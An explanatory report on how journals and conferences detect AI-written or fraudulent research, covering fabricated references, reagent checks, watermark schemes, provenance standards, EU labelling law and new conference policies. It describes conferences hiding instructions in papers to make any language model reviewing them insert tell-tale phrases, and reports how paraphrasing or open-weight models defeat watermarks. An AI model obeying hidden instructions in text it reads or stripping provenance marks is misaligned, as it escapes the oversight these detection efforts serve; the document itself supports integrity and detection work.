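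Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University submitted work to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference with nearly 20,000 submissions. He suspected that AI had written some of the reviews he received and asked for help on social media. Pangram then analysed the conference's reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

NeurIPS went further and used scores to reject papers. Of the 969 submissions to the position paper track, the chairs rejected 178 without a normal right of appeal and asked the authors of another 123 for evidence that they had followed the rule:

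| Outcome | Pangram score | Other evidence required | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected | 80% or more | An author had several solo submissions, or another rejected paper | 79 |
| Rejected | 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or made no declaration | 22 |
| Asked for evidence | 80–90% | None | 123 |

The chairs sensibly first checked 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. A false positive rate of almost 2% could still produce that result. At that rate, up to about 18 of the 969 papers could be false positives, though the AACR's results suggest the true number is far lower. Looking at several submissions by one author is also sound, for the reason Chakraborty and colleagues give.

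The rule for authors who denied using AI is harder to defend, because the harsher treatment that liars deserve also falls on innocent authors who truthfully deny it. A denial lowers the score needed for rejection to 50% and removes the chance to appeal. The chairs could have avoided this by asking those 22 groups of authors for their drafts, as they did with the 123.

The chairs concede that authors who used AI extensively but responsibly often look the same as those who broke the rule. They put the burden of showing the difference on authors, since reviewers are already overworked. That is defensible for a conference, where a rejected author can submit elsewhere, but it would be a poor standard for a finding of misconduct, which can end a career.

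Another conference, ICML 2026, looked for AI-written reviews without judging their style. The organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out, telling any language model that read them to include particular phrases in its review. Rao and colleagues, who developed such a method, choose the phrases at random and limit the chance of even one false accusation in the whole batch. Keeping that chance to 1% across 10,000 reviews means that an honest reviewer's risk of using the phrase by coincidence must be no more than about one in a million, a far lower false-positive rate than any test of writing style has achieved.

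ICML rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of its submissions, over breaches of its reviewing policy, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). When NeurIPS also hid prompts in papers to catch AI-written reviews, some reviewers objected that this treated them as suspects. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, noticed a hidden instruction, wrongly assumed the paper's authors had planted it to win a good review, and initially rejected their paper.

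Some journals do nothing even when a reviewer complains. *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (Munger, 2026) describes three manuscripts that reputable journals sent out for review within two months. Munger judged all three to be largely AI-written, with missing or incomplete disclosures, and told the editors, who declined to act. Their caution is understandable, because Munger was relying only on a reader's instinct. But editors can reject a paper for being bad, as Munger proposes, without proving that AI wrote it.

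## What can checking references, data and reagents catch?

An editor who can't prove that AI wrote a paper can still check whether the articles it cites exist and whether a printed DNA sequence matches the gene named in the text. The results don't depend on whether a scientist, a paper mill or a language model wrote the paper.

### Looking up a DNA sequence

In many cancer studies, researchers switch off one gene in a group of cells and observe what changes, an experiment called a gene knockdown. They treat those cells with a short sequence that matches the gene, and treat other cells with a control, a sequence that should match no human gene. Papers print both sequences as strings of letters, which almost nobody can interpret by eye.

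Labbé, Grima and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications*, describe a free program, Seek & Blastn, that checks these strings:

1. It extracts each sequence from the paper, along with the stated purpose: to target a gene, or to target nothing.
2. It looks the sequence up with BLASTN, a standard search tool that compares it with known genes.
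3. It compares the match with the stated purpose and flags any conflict.
4. A person who understands such experiments checks the flagged sequences.

In his 2024 slides, Labbé gives the example of a paper that describes one sequence as targeting the gene TPD52L2, and BLASTN matches the sequence to that gene. The paper also describes its control sequence as having nothing in common with any mammalian gene, but BLASTN matches it to the human gene NOB1. If the researchers used that control, it may have switched off NOB1 and spoiled the comparison.

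The idea for the program came from 48 suspiciously similar knockdown studies, 38 of which contained wrongly identified sequences. Some of the reported results were impossible, because the same sequence had served as both an active treatment and an inactive control, with different effects. *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* reports that the same wrong sequences turned up in papers about different genes, which is consistent with a paper mill reusing its material. By 2019 journals had retracted 14 of the 48 studies.

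On these 48 papers, the program flagged all 38 with errors and only one without. But the team had used the same papers to improve it. A second set of 155 papers was a harder test:

| | Wrong sequence, according to manual checks | No wrong sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 31 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 76 |

Recall was therefore 79%, and precision was 44% (31 of 71). Labbé and colleagues give the precision as 39%, but their denominator of 79 includes the eight papers the program missed. False alarms most often occurred because the program misread a gene name or the stated purpose of a sequence. In six papers the sequence came from another species.

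In an ordinary journal, most of the program's flags would be wrong. As many as a quarter of the papers in the second set contained errors because the team had looked for papers that resembled the first 48 or used known wrong sequences. *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* cites a later, manually checked screening that found wrong sequences in up to 4.2% of papers in the journal *Gene* and 12.6% in *Oncology Reports*. If the program made errors at the same rate in *Gene* as in the second set, about one flag in eleven would be right.

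The expert also has to look for sequences that target a different gene from the one named in the paper, because the program can't flag this error automatically. Of the 91 wrong sequences that the team listed, 43 had this error, and the team found about half of those by hand. Checking by hand is slow because some cancer papers contain 50 to 100 sequences.

A wrong sequence does not prove fraud, and Labbé and colleagues think most are honest mistakes. A typing error usually just makes the reagent less effective. A sequence that belongs to another gene does more damage, because other laboratories can repeat the experiment and get the same misleading result.

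Wrong controls are more suspicious than other misidentified sequences. In the second set, all ten papers with a wrong control had wording very close to that of the original 48, compared with 12 of the 28 papers with other misidentified sequences. The team measured similarity with intertextual distance, the method that had caught SCIgen papers. The result is partly circular, because the team found some of the second set by searching for sequences already known to be wrong.

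### A kind of microscopy that does not exist

Dozens of papers mention "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. Computing's *AI-enabled fakery has ‘infiltrated academic publishing’ say researchers* reports a possible origin, suggested by the software engineer Alexander Magazinov and a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym "Paralabrax clathratus". In a two-column paper from 1959, "vegetative" in the left column is opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that reads straight across the page would join them.

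This could explain how the phrase got into digitised text, but not why authors used it decades later. They may have copied it from one another, or a language model may have learned it from the badly scanned page and repeated it. The phrase may also be a translation error, because the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique.

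The phrase has appeared in journals from Springer Nature and Elsevier, and an Elsevier editor co-wrote one of the Elsevier papers. Any microscopist should have noticed it. But some of these authors may have done ordinary scanning electron microscopy and got the name wrong, so the phrase is better evidence of careless checking than of an invented experiment.

### Searching for references that do not exist

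Language models sometimes invent references, often by combining parts of real ones. Joe Shockman, who runs the company Grounded AI, calls the results "Frankenstein" citations, according to Nature. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found one in a computing education paper. The reference had a real title and the right conference but the wrong authors, who were all prominent in the field, which made it look plausible.

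Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched for such references in 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Their software extracted each reference and compared its title with those in bibliographic databases, using the formula

similarity = 1 − d / length of the longer title

where d is the number of single characters that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. If no title in the databases had a similarity of at least 0.9, the software flagged the reference.

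One wrong letter in an 86-character title leaves the similarity at 0.99, so the reference passes. But two wrong letters in a 15-character title reduce it to 0.87, and the software flags a paper that exists. Authors can also copy mistakes from a database. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, listed one 86-character title without its last three words. The remaining 60 characters give a similarity of 0.70, so the software would flag a reference copied from that entry.

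The software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then searched for the cited works by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated if they could find no such work, or if at least two important details, such as the authors and the page numbers, matched no reliable source. Only 295 of the 2,950 papers contained a confirmed fabrication:

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Share with a confirmed fabrication |
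|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 77% |

A conference that investigated only papers with four or more flagged references would be right in three-quarters of cases, but would catch just 59 of the 295.

The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. At EMNLP 2025, 3.7% of papers were affected. The true figures are probably higher, because the team checked only references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences' own publications.

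Other fields have had similar increases. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 30 fabricated references among 464 suspected ones. At the largest conference in that study, the number rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. GPTZero (2026) found more than 100 fabricated references in papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that these were spread over at least 53 papers, about 1% of the total. It also reports that papers submitted to ICLR 2026 contained over 50 fabricated references, and that reviewers had given some of those papers 8 out of 10.

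The largest search for fabricated references covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Its leader, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, described the results in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. The rate rose from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

Topaz began the project after a chatbot polishing one of his articles added a fabricated reference. He missed it when he checked the references, but the journal's editor caught it. His team's main technical problem was false alarms. They had to check more than 97 million references, so even an error rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 9,700 false accusations.

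### Penalties for unchecked text

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of arXiv, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Dietterich wrote that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper", according to 404 Media. The examples were fabricated references and leftover chatbot comments, including a comment with instructions to replace illustrative data with the authors' own results. Tay, a librarian, notes that Dietterich announced the policy in a thread on X rather than on arXiv's own site, but advises researchers to take it seriously.

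After the ban, authors must get each new paper accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026), in which this condition applies in some cases and typically ends after three such papers. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, unless somebody added their names without consent. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the collaboration to find and discipline the member who posted it.

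A leftover instruction to insert real data is among the clearest evidence that an author used a language model. A single fabricated reference is weaker evidence, because an author can copy one from another source without using a language model. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent 2024 paper on attacking chatbots and more than one published paper had cited it. They recommend corrections and better checking tools, and oppose immediate penalties.

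Their evidence supports caution about the ban, but it doesn't excuse the authors, who evidently cited a paper they had never opened. A reasonable policy would be to ask for a correction after one bad reference and keep the one-year ban for papers with several bad references or other signs of unchecked text.

Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that tools for catching such papers exist, but that they take a lot of work to test and install and soon go out of date.

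### Real data and trivial findings

A paper can pass all these checks and still be worthless. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines around 10,000 people in each two-year cycle, and anyone can download the results. The most recent release has over 700 variables. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* points out that using such respected data gives a paper instant credibility, and that nobody has to fake an image or invent a measurement to write it.

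*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) identified 341 papers that each linked one NHANES variable to one health condition. Journals published an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

Depression was the condition studied most often, with 28 papers linking it to factors such as vitamin C intake and poor dental health. Each paper reported a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as strong a link by chance if there were no real one. Researchers usually accept a result if p is below 0.05, so someone who tested 700 unrelated variables against depression could expect about 35 to pass by chance, and could write a separate paper about each.

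Statisticians correct for this by making the test stricter as the number of comparisons grows. Suchak and colleagues used the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction:

adjusted p = p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / rank

where m is the number of tests and rank is the result's position when all the p-values are sorted from smallest to largest. With 28 tests, each p-value is multiplied by about 110 and divided by its rank. A study linking depression to inflammatory bowel disease had a p-value of 0.002 and ranked 13th, so its adjusted value was 0.017 and it passed. The weakest result, for blood pressure, went from 0.044 to 0.17 and failed. Only 13 of the 28 passed.

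Failing the correction doesn't prove a finding false. Suchak and colleagues accept that the right number of tests is debatable. Their choice of 28 was arguably generous, since it counts only published results. If researchers also tested for links and found none, m, the number of tests, should be larger and fewer findings would remain significant.

Many of the papers also used only part of the data. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten left out some of the available survey years. Two of these papers linked the measure to diabetes, one with data from 2003–2018 and the other with data from 2017–2020, although the survey had the relevant data for 1999–2020. Trying several periods and reporting only the one with the strongest result is an easy way to get a low p-value, but a reader can't tell from the paper whether the authors did this.

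*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* later identified 411 NHANES papers that examined the same pair of variables as at least one other paper. There were 12 such papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Three of the pairs had six papers each.

The problem extends beyond one survey. *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* cites similar warnings about genetic studies that use UK Biobank, a large British health database. Suchak's co-author Matt Spick and other researchers have since compared the number of papers from 36 health datasets with forecasts based on the years before 2023. According to GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026), this comparison suggests that the surge in formulaic papers may be systematic, AI-assisted and accelerating.

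The evidence for AI's role is mostly the timing, which does not fit perfectly. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, too late to explain the jump to 33 papers that year. Ready-made software for downloading and analysing NHANES data was available by 2019. Probably this software sped up the analysis and chatbots later sped up the writing.

### What journals are doing about low-value papers

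Journals now receive very large numbers of these papers. 康 (2026), in *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*, summarises MedPage Today's reporting on AI-written medical research that adds little or nothing to knowledge. The publisher Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in 2025 because they were simple queries of public data, and over 3,000 of those used NHANES. Chatbots also make it easy to produce systematic reviews (summaries of all the research on a question) that contribute little.

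Anna Wexler, a journal editor at the University of Pennsylvania, called it "a little bit depressing and disheartening" to see colleagues submit AI-written articles, according to Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026).

Reference and plagiarism checks are little use against a formulaic paper with real sources and new wording. An editor can do better, without having to decide who wrote the text, by asking whether somebody has already published the same comparison, whether the authors used all the available years of data, and how many other links they tested. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, also suggest practical steps to help journals, reviewers and readers recognise such papers.

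Frontiers has gone further and now requires papers based only on public data to include a new experiment to confirm the result or additional data from the authors' own institution. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, would rather reduce the demand for papers, and wants universities to stop rewarding researchers for publishing in bulk.

### Why a mathematical proof is easier to check

Mathematics has a test that most science lacks. A mathematician can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then rejects the proof unless every step follows from the definitions, the axioms or an earlier step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician can write the numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n), and that is even by definition.

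An AI system can submit thousands of wrong proofs without getting one accepted, barring a bug in the proof checker. The author's identity and honesty make no difference. People still have to read the formal statement of the theorem, because if it contains a mistake, a valid proof could prove something else. That is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

A claim that cancer cells grew more slowly after a treatment reports an event in a laboratory. Software can check the paper's arithmetic, references and DNA sequences, but no check of the paper alone can establish that anyone grew the cells.

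Checking the data can only partly test the NHANES papers. Because the data are public, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm the result. But a correct calculation can't show that vitamin C protects against depression, or how many other vitamins the authors tried first.

### Which checks will better generators pass?

A generator can learn to pass any check that relies only on public information, because it can look up the same information before it writes. Sakai and colleagues note that AI agents that write papers can already retrieve references from databases, although the agents may also retrieve fabricated entries. BLASTN is free, so an agent could also use it to confirm that each sequence matches the gene named in the paper. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant quoted by 康, warns that it is no longer possible to tell real studies from fake ones. Invented references used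 to reveal AI-generated studies, but newer studies can look free of errors.

These checks would still be worth running, because honest authors make the same mistakes and a wrong sequence can mislead the next laboratory that uses it. Models that adapt to the checks by no longer inventing references also become more accurate, whereas avoiding "delve" only makes their text harder to recognise.

Finding out whether an experiment took place requires evidence from outside the paper, such as the original samples, the instrument's records, confirmation from the laboratory or an independent repetition. This is the weak point of the Frontiers rule, because readers can repeat an analysis of public data but can't tell whether anyone did the confirming experiment, which a language model can describe in a paragraph. The rule will keep out fabricated work only if somebody asks for the underlying records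 and verifies them with the institution. Records can still be forged, so the surest test is to repeat the experiment, as Cackowski and Zielske did when they failed to find the link reported in the prostate cancer paper.

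## Can watermarks, disclosure and identity checks show where a paper came from?

Provenance is evidence of a paper's origin that people or programs record while producing it, so an editor doesn't have to infer the origin from the finished text. It can help establish which tool wrote the text, who is responsible for it, and whether its findings are true, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. For example, a watermark can link a paper to a language model, but it can't show whether anyone ran the experiment.

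### How a secret key marks a text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a random number to choose among the probable ones. Often the choice hardly matters. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark is a statistical pattern that a secret key creates across many such small choices.

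John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a well-known scheme in 2023, which *BiMark* (2025) and *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) both describe:

1. Before each token, the program uses the key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary at random into favoured tokens, which make up a fraction γ, and the rest.
2. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every favoured token, which makes the model more likely to pick one.
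3. Later, a checker with the same key reconstructs the splits and counts the favoured tokens in the text.

Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight in the random choice by e^δ. Suppose the favoured tokens have a combined probability of 25% and δ is 0.9, so that e^δ is about 2.46. Their combined probability rises to (0.25 × 2.46) / (0.25 × 2.46 + 0.75), or 45%.

Somebody writing without the key will use favoured tokens only as often as chance predicts. The count then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains. The checker measures how far the actual count is from the expected one:

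z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens in the text and g is the number of favoured ones. With T = 200 and γ = 0.25, chance predicts 50 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the text contains 90, which is 45%, z is 40/6.1, or about 6.5. Unmarked text would contain that many less than once in a billion passages.

Shorter passages give much weaker evidence of a watermark. If 18 of 40 tokens are favoured, the share is still 45%, but z is only 2.9, and about one unmarked passage in 200 would score at least that high by chance.

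This method's main attraction is that its false positive rate does not depend on style. Detectors that use no watermark may mistake a second-language writer's plain wording for a machine's, but a watermark splits the vocabulary at random, so it is no more likely to favour plain words than fancy ones. The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, however, so the checker has to allow for repetition. Otherwise, a phrase that occurs 30 times in a paper could count as 30 pieces of evidence.

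The key can barely affect the choice of word when only one word is right. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". If an unfavoured token has a probability of 99%, a δ of 0.9 raises the favoured tokens' combined probability from 1% to only 2.4%. A stricter version of the scheme bans unfavoured tokens, but it can spoil predictable text, according to *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024). Scientific papers are full of gene names, measurements and standard procedures, so parts of them will probably carry a weak watermark.

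### SynthID-Text and its live trial

Google DeepMind published another scheme, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. The model draws several candidates according to its usual probabilities, and the program pairs them off. The program scores each candidate using the key and the last few tokens, and the higher score wins each pairing until one candidate is left. If one token is nearly certain to come next, almost all the candidates are that token and the tournament changes nothing.

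According to Nature Asia, SynthID-Text has one mode that preserves quality and another that gives up a little quality for a stronger watermark. The developers tested whether watermarking affected quality using about 20 million responses from live chats with Google's Gemini. Some users received watermarked answers and others did not, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly. In a separate controlled study, people who compared the two kinds of answer side by side saw no difference in quality.

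The live trial of SynthID is strong evidence that a watermark need not make a chatbot worse, but it did not test how well the mark survives in a journal article that several co-authors have revised. Google DeepMind (2024), which developed SynthID, wrote that it "isn't a silver bullet" for identifying AI-generated content.

### What a watermark misses

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company says the technology is early and has "significant limitations". *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the checker catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%.

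That is not accurate enough to screen abstracts, which are often about that length. If 2% of abstracts came from the model, nearly four in ten flags would be wrong. A whole paper has thousands of tokens, which would allow a much stricter threshold.

Rewriting makes a watermark harder to detect. 정 (2026), in *AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입*, reports that detection on 400-token passages fell from 92% to 66% when a tenth of the words changed, and to 17% when a quarter did.

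Many models have no watermark. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and whoever runs it controls the software that picks the tokens and can leave the watermark out. A paper mill using such a model has no reason to mark its papers. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) ran one open-weight model, Qwen, with and without the SynthID-Text watermark.

It is also easy to read too much into a positive result. Anthropic states that its checker can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Light proofreading should leave little trace, because nearly all the words are still the author's. But a translation carries the full mark, since Claude chose every word. A scientist who wrote a paper in Chinese and had Claude translate it would therefore get the same result as one who had Claude write the whole paper. If a journal treated the mark as evidence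 of misconduct, it would wrongly suspect the scientist who only used Claude to translate.

### Who can check for the mark?

Only someone with the company's key can reliably test for its watermark. In early December 2026 Anthropic's detector was still in private preview, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The company's examples of who can apply include regulators, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations, but not journals. OpenAI also planned to start with approved researchers and specialist organisations.

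Each company has its own key, so an editor would need several checkers and would have to combine their error rates. The European code of practice described below requires detectors to be made interoperable, and PPC Land reports that the deadline is 2 February 2027.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that a model is watermarked. In September 2026 Desyatirikov tried to do so for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The test repeatedly has the model reproduce a phrase and then choose one of four words. If the choice shifts consistently with the tokens just before it, a watermarking key may be the cause.

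A published version of this test found nothing in ten attempts. A redesigned version found a clear shift in Fable and none in two older Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some versions of the phrase more often than others, which could have distorted the result. An unwatermarked Qwen model showed a shift as large as Fable's. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic watermarked the older models and one of them developed the same pattern without refusing any requests.

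Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is the most likely explanation, but that the test does not prove it. A journal would therefore have to trust both the company's claim that its models apply the watermark and its stated error rate for the checker.

### Signed records, and why pasted text loses them

C2PA is an open standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The software that makes the file records how it was made, calculates a short code from the file's contents, and signs the record and the code with a private key. Anyone can check the signature using the matching public key. If somebody changes the file, the code no longer matches and the check fails.

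A valid signature is much firmer evidence than a watermark because it does not depend on a statistical threshold, but it is much easier to lose. The signed record is attached to the file, so copying a paragraph into a manuscript does not copy the record. Anthropic warns that converting or re-saving a file can also remove it. Publishers also create a new file when they typeset a manuscript. OpenAI therefore combines the two methods for images, using C2PA for detailed information and a watermark to preserve some signal if the record is lost.

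Signed records may be more useful for a paper's images than for its prose. Some camera manufacturers already use the C2PA standard to sign pictures. If a microscope signed each picture when it was taken, an editor could compare the signed original with the published figure. Signing would also make it harder to reuse one graph or blot under several names. It would not show that the sample on the slide was the one described in the paper.

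### What the law requires for text

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. That grace period has expired, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, and providers that do not comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

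The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out the details. Around 190 organisations had signed it by August 2026. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* reports that the Commission and the European AI Board accept adherence to the code as a way of showing compliance.

Under the code, signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields. They must also attach signed, time-stamped metadata. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets this description. Signatories may also choose to keep a log of generated text so that they can look up a passage later.

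The code combines several methods because none is good enough alone. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no marking technique yet meets all four of the law's requirements: effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. Garina adds that forensic detection, which works without a mark, does not yet count as reliable enough either.

Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, correcting grammar or making minor style changes does not require a mark, but summarising a text or rewriting its style, structure and meaning does. Many journals would recognise this distinction. The guidelines also specify that marking concerns how content was created, not who created it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. The law therefore deliberately prevents a mark from identifying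 the person responsible for a paper. This protects users' privacy, but journals have to establish responsibility in some other way.

A separate part of Article 50 requires a visible label on some published AI text about matters of public interest. These include scientific developments open to public debate, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Text that has passed human review or editorial control is exempt, so most journal articles probably need no label. But the review has to be substantive, so conference organisers who published SCIgen papers unread would struggle to claim the exemption.

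Companies have applied the same law differently. Anthropic marks text worldwide from all 19 models it lists, though the mark may be unreliable on six older ones under some settings. OpenAI planned to mark ChatGPT's output in the EU, and left the mark off by default for developers who build its models into their own products. The law does not require marks on text generated before August 2026. An unmarked manuscript may therefore have come from a person, an older model, an open-weight model or a chatbot user outside Europe.

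China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require chatbots and similar services to display a notice on generated text and to put a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. The rules also forbid malicious removal of labels. Neither kind of label is likely to survive when an author copies and pastes text into a manuscript, so they help journals less than a watermark does.

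### Asking authors what they used

Disclosure takes less work than any technical mark, and it can describe what the tool did. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed disclosure statements, and that researchers should treat these as a serious part of their work. The essay opens with a disclosure that GPT-5.6 Sol was used for tasks including checking facts and helping with the bibliography, and that a person did all the writing.

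A watermark could not show an editor that a chatbot helped with the bibliography. An editor who knows this can start by checking for invented references.

Conferences are moving from bans to disclosure. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose substantive use and take full responsibility. Both kinds of rule are hard to enforce when editors can't prove who wrote a sentence, but a disclosure rule lets honest authors use AI openly.

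In the cases researchers have measured, few authors disclosed their use of AI. At the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which requires disclosure, fewer than a quarter of authors who used AI disclosed it. Saad and Ting's figures for 2025 imply that only about one in 67 AI-assisted astronomy papers did so. Many journals do not require authors to declare language editing, so the astronomy figure does not show how often authors broke the rules. The AACR figure comes closer to showing this, though some authors may have thought that they did not need to disclose using AI to polish their English.

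Authors have an incentive to hide AI use, because reviewers may distrust it and undisclosed use will probably never be found out. Journals could reduce the penalty for disclosure by requiring every author to state whether they used AI, so that having a statement attracts no attention. They could also use watermarks to check some of the statements, since a strong watermark throughout a paper would be good evidence against an author who denied using AI. This may be a better use for watermarks than screening every submission.

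For honest authors, the main burden of disclosure is the time it takes to keep track of their AI use. Vague rules add to the burden, because a researcher who asks a chatbot for a synonym, a summary of an article and a correction to some code may not know which of these to report.

### Checking that the authors exist

Identity checks address a different kind of fraud, in which people use false identities. They could have stopped the impostor who became a Hindawi guest editor under a former student's name, and they would make it harder to invent reviewers. They do little against the sale of authorship, because the buyers are real people who want their own names on the paper. The Estonian journalists who bought a place on a paper, for example, could have passed a passport check.

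The simplest proof of identity is an email address at a university or company, but it is weak proof, because somebody apparently bought a block of such addresses for one of Hindawi's special issues. ORCID is a register that gives researchers a permanent identification number, but people create their own accounts, so a number alone proves very little. An ORCID record is more convincing when an employer or funder has confirmed its entries.

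Stricter checks burden some honest authors more than others. FAccT requires authors to have an account on OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use to handle submissions. In a notice published on 15 October 2026, Jacobs and colleagues warn that verification may take a couple of weeks for people with no institutional affiliation, and recommend that they sign up by the next day. An independent researcher who heard about the requirement late could miss the deadline, while a professor with a university address would hardly notice it.

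Identity checks might be worth the delay for guest editors and reviewers, who have power over other people's papers and are far fewer than authors. A publisher could reasonably phone a university before letting someone edit a special issue. Phoning about every co-author would be expensive and would mostly confirm that ordinary researchers are who they say they are.

### STOC 2027 asks authors to explain their work

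The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to find out whether authors understand what they submit. AI tools now let people solve important open problems without knowing the field, its standards or why the problem matters, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The programme committee of 99 researchers worried about a flood of submissions and about speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

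Other conferences were already growing fast. Submissions to SODA, another theory conference, rose by 50% in a year. ICLR, the AI conference, went from 20,000 to 60,000. STOC's committee therefore adopted several rules as experiments:

| Rule for 2027 | Committee's reason | Likely cost to honest authors |
|---|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | Leaves time to discuss each paper | Small, except for people with many collaborators |
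| Reviewers see the authors' names | Authors should stand behind their work, and conflicts of interest are easier to avoid | Reviewers may favour famous names |
| Submitted papers are public | Discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality | Others can see which papers the conference turned down |
| A video of 20 to 30 minutes explains the paper | Shows whether an author understands the result | Hours of preparation, and a disadvantage for poor speakers |

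Under STOC's call for papers, everyone may use language models, including reviewers. Authors must disclose substantive use but not minor copy-editing, and the committee suggests that every paper include a paragraph on AI methods, even if the authors used none. Authors can ask the chair for an exception to any rule. They must also post each paper on arXiv before the deadline. Since arXiv limits each submitter to two papers a month, a researcher with five would have to start early or have co-authors post some of them.

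The video is the most original and demanding measure. An author must present it personally and appear on screen, although AI may help with the slides and editing. If no video arrives by the deadline, the conference treats the paper as withdrawn. Production quality does not count, but reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*.

That last rule seems too harsh. A correct and important proof could fail because its author is nervous or speaking a second language, and a fluent speaker could present a proof that somebody else or a language model had found. It would be fairer to treat a poor talk as a reason to ask the authors questions. But the committee is right that a conference is partly for hearing people explain their results, and a speaker who can't do that is of little use to the audience.

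Only one author has to appear in the video, so it provides no evidence about the others and would not expose a customer who had bought fourth place in the author list. The video also isn't meant to show who wrote the text. Someone who had an AI system find a proof, then studied the proof until they could explain it, would pass, which is consistent with the committee's aim.

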